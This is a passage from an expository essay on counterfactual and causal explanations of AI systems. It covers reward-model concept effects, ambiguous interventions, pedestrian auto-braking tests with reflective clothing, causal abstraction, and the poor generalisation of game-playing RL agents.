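$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w=1\\[4pt] R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w=0\end{cases}$$

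In both cases, $\delta$ is the reward of the rewrite with the concept minus the reward of the rewrite without it. Averaging $\delta$ over all responses estimates the concept's average effect. One can also average only over the responses that originally had the concept, or only over those that didn't. These averages may differ, because making a helpful response unhelpful may not lower the reward by as much as the reverse change raises it.

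To prove that this works, Reber and colleagues divide a response into the concept $W$, the features $Z$ that rewriting never affects (such as the topic) and the features $\xi$ that it may affect (such as spelling). They make two assumptions:

1. The rewriter draws the new $\xi$ from the same distribution whichever way it is changing the concept. GPT-4o must not be more likely to fix typos when it makes a text positive than when it makes one negative.
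2. The reward is a sum, $R = R_{W,Z}(W,Z) + R_\xi(\xi)$. A typo must cost the same whatever the sentiment and topic.

Let $\xi'$ be the features after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ the features after the second. For a response that originally had the concept, the expected value of $\delta$ is

$$\big(R_{W,Z}(1,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\xi'')]\big) - \big(R_{W,Z}(0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\xi')]\big) = R_{W,Z}(1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(0,Z)$$

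The two expectations are equal under the first assumption, so they cancel. This leaves the effect of changing only the concept in the original response, because under the second assumption the response's original spelling would have added the same amount to both sides. The same argument covers responses that lacked the concept. If the rewards are also bounded and the responses are independent samples, the estimate is right on average, and its error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of responses.

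The cancellation happens only on average. In any one review, the second rewrite may improve the grammar slightly more than the first did, and $\delta$ will include the difference. RATE therefore measures a concept's average effect on rewards across many texts. Reber and colleagues distinguish this from the kind of explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A person who wants to know why her own text got a low score would need a further argument to apply the average to her case.

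### Experiments with known effects

Reber and colleagues tested the method on concepts whose effects they could be fairly sure of. The first was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6, while both rewritten versions scored −5.6. As the share of misspelt words increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

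Next they measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier's output. This effect should also be about zero. They selected sets of reviews in which the correlation between length and positive sentiment rose from none to perfect. As it rose, the naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards but stayed near zero, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved.

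A third test used 5,148 responses rated for helpfulness. The true effect of helpfulness was unknown, but it shouldn't depend on how the researchers selected the sample. As they selected samples in which helpful responses were increasingly likely to be complex, the naive estimate of the effect rose. Both rewriting methods gave roughly constant estimates, and those from the double rewrite varied less.

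These results are encouraging, but the clearest test is an easy one for the method. GPT-4o fixes typos when rewriting in both directions, so the first assumption holds almost automatically. The effect was zero in both tests where it was known, so they don't show whether RATE correctly estimates the size of a nonzero effect.

On well-known reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT had built one of these models to correct suspected biases in an earlier model, including a preference for long responses. According to RATE, the new model reduced that preference less than the naive estimates suggest, and it may now penalise complexity.

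### When the second rewrite doesn't help

The method fails if the off-target changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose again that sentiment has no effect and that a clean review scores 5, but the rewriter adds a sentence whenever it makes a review positive, which raises the reward by 0.5, and removes that sentence when it makes the review negative again. Every rewritten positive version scores 5.5 and every rewritten negative version scores 5, so the double rewrite gives an estimated effect of 0.5. The single rewrite gives 0.5 for reviews that were originally negative and 0 for those that were positive. If half the reviews were positive, the average is 0.25, so the double rewrite doubles the error it was meant to correct.

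Something similar seems to have happened in one of the sample texts that Reber and colleagues print. The original lists what a degree in criminal justice can provide. GPT-4o made the text negative by saying what the degree can't provide, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When it made the text positive again, the reward rose to 0.109. The single rewrite gives an effect of 0.068 and the double rewrite 0.070. But the negative version is presumably also false, and the falsehood may have lowered the reward. Comparing the rewrites can't separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of the negativity, because only the negative version has the error.

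In another sample, the correction does help. The original response is a question about what the user means by "task rabbit". When GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive, it answered the user's question instead, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When GPT-4o made the text negative again, it kept the answer, and the reward fell only to 0.094. The single rewrite gives an estimated effect of 0.031 for positive sentiment, but most of that seems to come from answering the question. The double rewrite gives 0.014, because it compares two texts that both answer the question.

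The double rewrite fails in a different way when the concept's effect depends on off-target features. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment in clean text and nothing in text with typos, and 30% of the original texts have typos. The average effect of sentiment on the originals is 0.7, but the double rewrite measures the effect on texts without typos and gives 1, which is correct only for clean texts.

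Some concepts don't fit some texts. One response in the data is a question about whether the user wants clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square, which is neither positive nor negative. After two rewrites, the question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by eye and use only data where the concept makes sense. They accept that judging the quality of rewrites is ultimately subjective.

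Other researchers have tried to make the check more systematic. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to judge whether each rewritten text was still based on the original, and a person could overrule it. This catches rewrites that are unrelated to the original, but not ones that only fix spelling. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a stricter check, in which two language models score each rewrite from 1 to 10. To score high, a rewrite must add or remove the chosen feature and preserve the rest as far as possible. One of the judges, GPT-5-mini, also writes the rewrites, so it is important that a second model scores them too.

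People have trouble with this check too. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) covers everyday rewriting requests, such as fixing a text's grammar or making its tone more cautious. Human annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning, but disagreed about which claims had changed in meaning. A judge looking for changes in meaning may also miss a change in style that affects the system's output.

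### Testing explanations against a known causal structure

If researchers can't fully check a rewrite by reading it, they can test a method on texts whose causal structure they designed. In an earlier benchmark, CEBaB (2022), people wrote the counterfactuals by editing short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts, such as whether the reviewer liked the ambience. The benchmark treated the resulting change in a model's output as the concept's true effect. But a person editing a review can also change things other than the intended concept.

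*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editor with a structural causal model. Its three sets of texts are applicants' personal statements, nurses' interviews about their work, and forum posts about symptoms. Each set has at least eight concepts. For each text, the causal model's equations first determine the value of each concept. GPT-4o then writes the text from these values, an outline based on real texts of the same kind, and some facts about an imaginary author.

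To make the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same outline and author. In the personal statements, for example, changing the applicant's gender can also change their education, because one of the equations makes education depend on gender. The researchers turn off GPT-4o's randomness so that the same instructions always produce the same text. This is Pearl's three-step procedure, and they can carry it out exactly because they know every equation and random value.

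Toker and colleagues used these pairs to test methods that estimate how much a concept affects a model's output. In one method, a language model edits the text to change the concept. Matching methods edit nothing. To find out what more work experience would do for an applicant, they look for a similar statement by someone who has more experience and compare the model's outputs for the two. These are the averages over five models and three sets of texts:

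| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Effects in the right order (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model edits the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match by general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The right-hand column measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on an output. The edited texts did no better than guessing, which would score about 0.5. On CEBaB, the ranking was reversed, and edits by language models beat matching.

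Toker and colleagues suggest that language models do well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how people edit short texts, and CEBaB's true effects come from human edits. This is plausible, and it would mean that CEBaB partly rewarded methods for making the same off-target changes as the human editors. But the new benchmark's design also affects its ranking. Matching benefits because the statements it can choose from come from the same process as the counterfactuals. A language model that edits the text has to guess what else the benchmark's equations would change along with the concept. Some of its errors may therefore be wrong guesses about these consequences, and the averages don't separate them from careless changes elsewhere in the text.

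The known equations also let researchers check whether a model has learned the right effects. From the nurses' interviews, models predict how likely a nurse is to experience violence at work. Changing her age shifts the true answer by 1.154 on the researchers' scale. The same change shifted the prediction of a Qwen-2.5 model trained on the interviews by 1.045, but that of a T5 model with the same training by only 0.512. GPT-4o had no such training, and its prediction shifted by 0.300. Toker and colleagues attribute its low sensitivity to how developers train commercial models to treat demographic attributes, though they didn't test this.

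Even in LIBERTy, the second assumption holds only in a particular sense. The outline, the author and the unaffected concepts stay the same, but changing the value of one concept can lead GPT-4o to phrase an unrelated sentence differently. If the new phrasing changes a model's output, the benchmark counts this as part of the concept's true effect. That is correct by the benchmark's definition, since the change of concept caused the new phrasing, but an applicant who asks whether more work experience would have helped her probably doesn't mean to include the effect of differently worded, unrelated sentences.

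## One description, many inputs: when a change is ambiguous

Even with a tool that changes only the concept she names, an editor has to decide how to change it. To make a review friendlier, for instance, she has to choose the friendly words. A concept-level change is an ambiguous intervention if it can be made in several ways that have different effects on the output. The third of the four assumptions is that the change isn't ambiguous.

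### Sixteen images and one bar

The problem appears even in images two pixels wide and two high. Each pixel is black or white, so there are 16 possible images. A bar is again a completely black row. The top row is completely black in four images and the bottom row in four. One image is in both groups, so seven images contain a bar. The system in this example answers yes if the top-left pixel is black and no otherwise.

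| | System answers yes | System answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Bar (7 images) | 5 | 2 |
| No bar (9 images) | 3 | 6 |

Bars are a fairly good guide to this system's output, which is yes for 71% of the images with a bar and 33% of the others. The system outputs no for the blank white image. What would it have output had there been a bar? Blackening the top row changes the output to yes, but blackening the bottom row leaves it at no. Each edit changes two pixels and adds exactly one bar, with no stray marks. The question has no single answer, because "had there been a bar" describes both edits equally well.

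Choosing the nearest image with a bar doesn't help here, because both are two pixels away. For some other images, one is nearer. If the top-right pixel is already black and the rest are white, completing the top row takes one pixel and blackening the bottom row takes two, so the nearest image with a bar gets a yes. But this answers the narrower question of what would happen if we added the bar that requires changing the fewest pixels.

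Whether a change is ambiguous depends on the starting image. Three of the nine images without a bar have a black top-left pixel. Completing either row leaves that pixel black, so the system would still have answered yes if there had been a bar. For the other six, completing the top row gives a yes and completing the bottom row gives a no.

Whether a change is ambiguous also depends on the system. For example, adding a bar is never ambiguous for a pixel counter that outputs yes when there are two or more black pixels.

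A better editing tool would not remove the ambiguity, because nobody can add a bar without putting it in some row. This makes the change to the top-left pixel different from an off-target change, such as GPT-4o correcting typos when it rewrites a review. A sufficiently careful rewriter could reverse the review's sentiment and leave the typos.

### Total cholesterol

The general argument comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004). Theories of causal inference usually assume that when someone sets exactly one variable to a new value, it doesn't matter how she sets it. Spirtes and Scheines point out that this assumption often fails for variables defined in terms of other variables.

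In a hypothetical example, researchers find that high cholesterol seems to cause heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it. Low-cholesterol diets differ in how much they change each kind, so experiments with different diets give very different results.

Spirtes and Scheines make this precise by letting each kind of cholesterol be either high or low. Total cholesterol is low if both kinds are low, medium if exactly one is high, and high if both are.

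| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium therefore gives him either a 0.1 or a 0.8 chance of heart disease, depending on the treatment. In this model, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so the rate of heart disease in the whole population is 0.484. The description "total cholesterol set to medium" covers one treatment that cuts the risk to about a fifth of the average and another that raises it by about two-thirds.

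A randomised trial would not reveal this ambiguity. Suppose every treated patient takes a drug that leaves HDL high and LDL low. Researchers will find a 0.1 chance of heart disease at medium total cholesterol, but they couldn't tell from the data that a different drug could produce the same total and a 0.8 chance. Randomisation removes confounding, but it doesn't vary how doctors change cholesterol. Testing a detector on an edited photograph has the same limitation, because an engineer who reruns the test a thousand times still tests only one way of brightening the coat.

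Some changes to a defined variable do have a single effect, which Spirtes and Scheines call determinate. In the second version of their example, the chance of heart disease is 0.1 at low total cholesterol, 0.3 at medium and 0.8 at high, regardless of how much of the total is HDL. But HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has a determinate effect on heart disease but an ambiguous effect on the other disease, because HDL could be either high or low. Similarly, a concept can be precise enough to explain one of a system's outputs but too vague to explain another.

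Ignoring ambiguity can lead to false conclusions as well as incomplete ones. Spirtes and Scheines suppose that researchers have measured total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, one caused by HDL and one by LDL. In the first version of the example, a standard method that assumes unambiguous changes concludes that changing total cholesterol has no effect on either of the other diseases. But a drug that lowers the total by lowering HDL would affect the disease caused by HDL. A method that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell" instead. It gives a definite answer for two of the twelve possible effects of one measured variable on another, compared with six for the standard method.

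Some questions can still be answered when a method allows for ambiguity. In the second version, the cautious method still finds the correct effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. Among people with the same total, having one of the other diseases no longer helps predict heart disease, and the method can detect this in the data.

An effect is determinate only if different ways of making the change have exactly equal results. Causal inference usually assumes that such equalities don't happen by chance, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax that assumption to allow for determinate effects. The requirement is less demanding than it sounds for an AI system's decisions, because two coats can give a detector different scores and still have the same effect, as long as both scores are above the threshold for reporting a pedestrian.

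### What to say when the ways disagree

The simplest fix is to describe the change in more detail. "The system would have answered yes if the top row had been black" is true of the blank image, and "his risk would have been lower if his LDL had been low" is true of a patient with low HDL and high LDL. But it can be hard to know which distinction to draw. The researchers in the cholesterol example can't draw the right one because they don't know there are two kinds of cholesterol. With a neural network, the distinction that matters may have no name, and a detailed enough description may become a list of pixel values. That would again be a claim about inputs, and it wouldn't answer the person who asked about clothing in her own terms.

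Another repair is to average over the possible ways. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the inputs that would count as making the change, $f(x_k)$ the system's output for each (1 for yes and 0 for no) and $q_k$ the weight that each receives, with the weights adding up to 1. The average output after the change is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k\, f(x_k)$$

For the blank image, the average is 1/2 if the two rows receive equal weight and 5/7 if the seven images with a bar receive equal weight. For medium cholesterol, the average risk is 0.45 if the two ways of having it are equally likely, and 0.61 if they occur in the proportions found among people who already have medium cholesterol, most of whom have high LDL. Each figure is correct for its weights, so an average means little unless they are stated.

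Methods that use a generator or a language model to make the change leave this choice to the tool. When Reber and colleagues measured the effect of positive sentiment on a reward model, they averaged over the ways GPT-4o made texts more positive. Another rewriter equally careful about typos might have chosen different words and produced a different effect.

The average risk of 0.45 can be useful to someone who sets one policy for many people, such as a health service that expects half its patients to take each drug. It is less useful to a patient, who will take one of the drugs and face a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8.

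Spirtes and Scheines regard the full range of effects as the most informative answer when nothing more is known about how someone will make the change. For a system that answers yes or no, that range can include both answers and still be worth reporting, because it shows the person that her question needs a finer description. If every way of making the change gives the same output, the original explanation is correct as it stands. Research on causal abstraction bases a formal condition for human-level models on the requirement that the outputs agree in this way.

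For photographs, however, nobody can list all the ways to make a coat brighter, so even ten successful edits don't prove that every brighter coat would have changed the output. If the other assumptions hold, one successful edit shows that some brighter coat would have. That may be enough for a person choosing a coat, as long as the explanation includes which coat it was.

### Three cars and four outfits

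The pedestrian explanation in Druce and colleagues' paper was hypothetical, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, has since tested how a pedestrian's clothing affects automatic emergency braking in real cars. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports on three 2023 models, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph in the dark while an adult-sized dummy crossed in front of it.

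The dummy wore one of four outfits. One was a black sweatshirt and trousers, and another was the same in white. The third added a jacket of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source, to the black clothing. The fourth had narrow retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints of the black clothing, in a pattern like the one on road workers' uniforms. The researchers tested every outfit with no street lighting, with 10 lux of light on the crosswalk and with the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. These are the average reductions in speed before impact with low-beam headlights, where 100% means that the car stopped in time:

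| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
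| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the Honda hits a woman dressed in black at a crosswalk lit at 10 lux, and she asks whether it would have slowed down if her clothes had been easier to see. Judging by these averages, it would have lost nearly all its speed if she had worn white. With the reflective jacket or the strips, it would not have slowed at all, slightly worse than its response to black.

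The table has results for 18 comparisons, across the Honda and the Mazda, between a more conspicuous outfit and black clothing under the same lighting. The car slowed more for the more conspicuous outfit in six comparisons, less in nine and equally in three. The most effective outfit also differed between the two cars. The Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for white clothing at every level of lighting, but the Honda never slowed for the jacket.

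As with the four-pixel images, the change is ambiguous only in some circumstances. Without street lighting, the Honda didn't slow for any outfit, so none of the three alternatives would have helped. The Subaru stopped in every run but one.

An average can also mislead. With no street lighting, the Mazda's speed reduction was 30% for black clothing, 53% for the jacket and zero for the strips. The three conspicuous outfits average 30%, the same as for black, so someone who saw only that figure might conclude that clothing makes no difference to this car.

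The dummy physically wore the clothes and the car's own sensors recorded it, so unnatural pixels from image editing can't explain why the outfits gave different results. An engineer could reasonably treat the three outfits as separate changes rather than versions of one change, since the white outfit covers the legs, for instance, while the jacket leaves them black. But official advice to pedestrians groups them together. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025) cites a New York State committee that tells people to wear light colours and add reflective material.

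The outfits are alike in making the wearer easier for people to see. Strips on moving joints help drivers quickly recognise a walking person, according to IIHS researcher David Kidd. A braking system may not respond to the same pattern, and "conspicuous clothing" may not correspond to any single kind of input for it.

### How much the braking tests establish

The results are less certain than the table might suggest. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) ran up to three trials for each combination of outfit, lighting level and crossing direction, stopping early after two clear failures or two near-complete stops in a row. The 167 trials produced 39 average speed reductions, including those from tests with high beams, so each average rests on about four trials. With four trials, replacing one full stop with a complete failure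 lowers the average by 25 percentage points.

Small differences in the table therefore mean little, and even some large ones are uncertain. The Honda's reduction for white clothing fell from 95% to 62% as the light increased, which IIHS describes as better performance with less light. But Kidd and Spivey see no evidence that extra street lighting made braking worse. They did no statistical tests because they had few cars, which behaved very differently from one another.

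The finding about strips is firmer. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any trial with the strips, at any of the three lighting levels or from either side of the road, although both slowed for plain black clothing in some of the same conditions.

The tests also involved whole braking systems, not only the software that recognises pedestrians in camera images. Each car had at least one forward-facing camera, two of the three also had radar, and each system had to determine when to brake. A car that didn't slow may have failed to detect the dummy, or may have detected something and not braked for it. The results therefore support claims about braking, but not about what a vision system recognised.

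Nobody knows why the strips had this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as separate pieces rather than as a whole person. They add that real workwear has its strips on bright fluorescent material, which might make the wearer look like a whole person.

### Workwear, vests and school bags

A later study tested actual workwear. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American Automobile Association, covers four newer cars, again at 25 mph. The dummy wore either its standard non-reflective clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, made to the American standard for high-visibility clothing. These are the numbers of night-time runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy without street lighting:

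| Car | Standard clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 |

In total, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with standard clothing and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothing. Although the totals are similar, the clothing seemed to matter for the Accord, which braked in three runs with standard clothing and in none with high-visibility clothing. By day, the high-visibility clothing did not reduce the number of collisions any car avoided.

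Five runs are too few to be sure about any one car. The Accord braked in three runs, all with standard clothing. If clothing made no difference, there would still be a one in twelve chance of all three falling among the five standard-clothing runs. The CR-V's complete failure with reflective clothing makes a real effect more plausible, but the CR-V is a different Honda model and was tested with a different outfit.

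In 2026 the German automobile club ADAC tested six more cars at night. For each car and type of dummy, the baseline was the highest speed at which the car could still avoid a dummy without reflective clothing. All six cars stopped for an adult in an ordinary reflective vest. Nearly all failed to brake in time for an adult in standard reflective workwear, or for a child with reflective clothing and a school bag, although every car had recognised a child in dark clothes. Most people would call both the vest and the workwear "reflective clothing", so that description again covers changes with opposite results.

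Because the test starts at the limit of a car's ability, even a slight delay in braking can cause a collision, while an improvement would not show up. But the Austrian newspaper Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that some cars didn't brake for the child at all. If the school bag was added along with the reflective clothing, the test also changed two things at once, and the bag could have contributed to the failures.

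ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users rather than the sensors. *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, in the Czech car magazine Auto.cz, reports that some of the six cars had only cameras while others also had radar, and that ADAC didn't establish why any particular car failed. In *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, from the German news agency dpa-AFX, an ADAC spokesman says the club's experts guess that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems.

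If they are right, ADAC's results would fit a finer description, that the cars cope with reflective clothing unless it has strips near the ground. That would explain why the work trousers caused trouble and the vest didn't. But the Honda CR-V never slowed for a reflective jacket worn with plain black trousers, so even this description would be too coarse for that car.

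## Testing whether a human-level causal model fits the system

The guess that cars cope with reflective clothing unless it has strips near the ground is a small causal model, with two concepts as causes and braking as the effect. With such a model, anyone could answer questions about clothing without more track tests. But the model has to be a sound summary of the braking system, and it might not be, even if it fits every outfit tested. Research on causal abstraction gives an exact condition for when a coarse causal model summarises a detailed one. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a version of this condition in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern developed it in 2019.

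### Changing first or summarising first

Take a made-up lender whose software has three input fields, in thousands of pounds, and approves at a score of 100 or more:

score = 2 × salary + 2 × bonus + savings

People would rather talk about income, so we add salary and bonus together and write a coarse model, score = 2 × income + savings. An applicant has a salary of 27, a bonus of 3 and savings of 16. If we first change the fields to a salary of 36 and a bonus of 6, the software returns 2 × 36 + 2 × 6 + 16 = 100, which we summarise as an income of 42 and a score of 100. If we summarise first, her income is 30, and setting it to 42 in the coarse model also gives a score of 2 × 42 + 16 = 100. The order makes no difference here, or for any other salary and bonus that add up to 42.

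In general, let $L$ be the detailed model, $H$ the coarse one, and $\tau$ the function that turns a state of $L$ into a state of $H$. Let $I$ be an intervention on $L$ and $\omega(I)$ the matching intervention on $H$. The coarse model is an exact abstraction if

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L^{I})\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H^{\omega(I)}\big)$$

for every intervention $I$ on an agreed list, where "Solve" means computing all the variables from the equations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out Beckers and Halpern's rule for which interventions match. Setting the salary to 36 and the bonus to 6 matches "income = 42", because it fixes the income at 42 and leaves everything else in the coarse model open. Setting only the salary to 36 matches nothing, because the bonus could still be anything.

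A second lender gives bonuses half the weight of salaries:

score = 2 × salary + bonus + savings

An applicant with savings of 16, a salary of 42 and no bonus scores 100, while an applicant with the same savings, a salary of 36 and a bonus of 6 scores 94. Both have an income of 42, so any coarse model that uses only income and savings gives them the same score and is wrong about at least one. The same ambiguity made total cholesterol a poor guide to heart disease.

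The problem might never show up in past decisions. If every applicant on file receives a tenth of her income as a bonus, the coarse model score = 1.9 × income + savings reproduces all the second lender's scores exactly. But if someone's bonus alone goes up by 10, the software adds 10 points and the coarse model adds 19. A causal model can therefore fit every observation and still give wrong answers to counterfactual questions.

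The condition is strict, but we can relax it in several ways. One way is to allow a small error. Suppose a third lender gives bonuses a weight of 1.8 and salaries a weight of 2, and bonuses never exceed a fifth of income. The coarse model score = 1.98 × income + savings is then wrong by at most 0.02 × income. At an income of 42, that is 0.84 points, so the model can give the wrong decision only for applicants within a point of the threshold. A second way is to count how often the two models agree over many interventions. A third is to shorten the list of interventions. The second lender passes if we only ever change salary and bonus in proportion, but then we can't use the coarse model to answer an applicant who asks about changing only her bonus. A high rate of agreement can also mislead her if the models disagree on the change she asked about.

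*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match doesn't show where the detailed model represents each concept. Beckers and Halpern's stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires each coarse variable to have a separate group of detailed variables. The first lender satisfies this, since salary and bonus make up income. A grid of pixels can't satisfy it for "contains a horizontal bar" and "contains a vertical bar", because each depends on every pixel. If a network treats the two bars as separate, it has to separate them after the input.

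### A causal model of an agent

For a pedestrian detector, the detailed model would have to include the street and the camera as well as the network, and nobody has written one. Games avoid this difficulty, and Druce and colleagues tried their separate causal model on game-playing agents. The causes in their model are facts about the game, such as where the enemies are, and the effects are the agent's actions. The researchers planned to learn the model by changing one fact at a time and recording how the agent responded. An explanation program could then query the model to find which changes would have led to a different action.

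Even an accurate model returns too many answers. Druce and colleagues found that there are almost always many changes that would alter an agent's decision. One large change may be enough, or several small ones, and one change can strengthen or cancel the effect of another. A user with limited time needs a short list, so the answers have to be ranked.

A standard example from the philosophy of causation shows that people don't accept every true counterfactual as an explanation. Some flowers died because nobody watered them. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had, but people give only the first as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues' preference for the smallest change doesn't distinguish the two, since one person watering the flowers is as small a change as another doing so. People single out the gardener because watering was his job, and an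 equation for how flowers respond to water doesn't include that.

Similarly, suppose a detector misses a pedestrian but would have detected her if she had worn a brighter coat or if the street lamp had been working. A causal model that passes every test supports both explanations. Choosing the coat suggests that she should have dressed differently, while choosing the lamp suggests that the council should have repaired it. Druce and colleagues regard ranking explanations automatically as an open research problem, and any solution may have to take into account people's views about who should have done what.

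### An agent without a rule

Druce and colleagues used DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring, to train their first agent to play the maze game Amidar. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level. Sometimes it moved towards an enemy and turned into a side passage at the last moment, which looked like skilful dodging. The researchers hoped for explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy hadn't been there."

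Their program never produced sensible ones. When they changed the situation, the agent's responses followed no consistent pattern. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent rather than their program. The agent's score fell sharply every time they removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the maze as already visited, or moved the player elsewhere.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe such tests in detail in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote a copy of Amidar whose game state they could edit, and trained an agent of the same type for about 50 million actions. The game always starts the same way, so even a small edit at the start creates a situation that the agent can't have met in training. In one example, they filled in one passage before the game began. The agent then had slightly less to do, but earned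 only about a tenth of its usual points.

The worst results came from filling in one to four passages and from starting the player in a random place. The agent mostly stood still, and often the game ended before it had covered a single passage. Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on each altered game to check that it was still possible to do well:

| Change to the game | New agent's points, relative to the original agent in the ordinary game |
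|---|---|
| One passage added | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |
| One to four passages filled in | 77% |
| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The first four rows show that these games were not much harder. In the last row, the original agent oddly scored low with fewer enemies. Witty and colleagues don't explain this result, so it is difficult to interpret.

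Some changes to the training and the network helped somewhat. An agent that began every training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as many points in the altered games, and agents with smaller networks also did better. Longer training raised the score in the ordinary game but slightly lowered it in the altered ones.

Druce and colleagues conclude that their agent had memorised good actions for familiar situations, and that its actions were "fundamentally unexplainable". They compare it to an actor who leaves the stage because that is in the script, and who can't say what he would have done in a different scene. The comparison only partly fits, because an actor might have no answer, whereas the agent always does something. If an experimenter moves an enemy and the agent turns left, then it would have turned left had the enemy been there. But the agent lacked a rule that would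 let anyone predict its response to the next change. A table listing its action for every possible game state would be an accurate causal model, but far too long to explain anything. The failed search is evidence against a short model in terms of enemies and passages, and weaker evidence against one in other terms.

A high score in an altered game can also support the wrong explanation. Tosch and colleagues tested whether an Amidar agent had learned to avoid enemies, and the agent did surprisingly well at first. They then found that, at the start of the game, it was using up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies unharmed.

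### Which algorithms generalise

Druce and colleagues compared DQN with two other algorithms to find out whether other agents would be easier to explain. PPO adjusts the agent's probabilities of choosing each action directly. MuZero learns to predict what will happen and uses the predictions to plan. All three did well in the environments they had trained in and poorly in environments that differed even subtly.

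PPO was the least brittle. CoinRun is a platform game designed to supply many different levels. After training on 10,000 variants, PPO succeeded in 90% of new ones and DQN in 80%. In CartPole, where the task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, Druce and colleagues varied the starting positions far more in the tests than in training. PPO balanced the pole for 500 steps in 92% of the tests and DQN in 82%. MuZero, which predicted 50 steps ahead, did best over the first 50 steps but came between the other two at 500. Longer predictions took too much computing time, and Druce and colleagues couldn't get MuZero to run on Amidar or StarCraft II.

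### Simpler games, worse play

An agent that fails in a harder game may just need more skill, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), concentrates on making games easier. HackAtari, their collection of altered Atari games, changes values in the console's memory during play. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and the coconuts they throw are gone.

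Every type of agent scored lower on about 30 variations of 17 games than on the originals. For 15 games, people recruited online practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. They did clearly better on the variation in 13 games and worse in two. IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based agent, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, though its average over the larger set of variations stayed above the human reference level.

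The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues chose those 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. People could also adapt during their 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. That difference matters little for explanations, which concern the network as it is.

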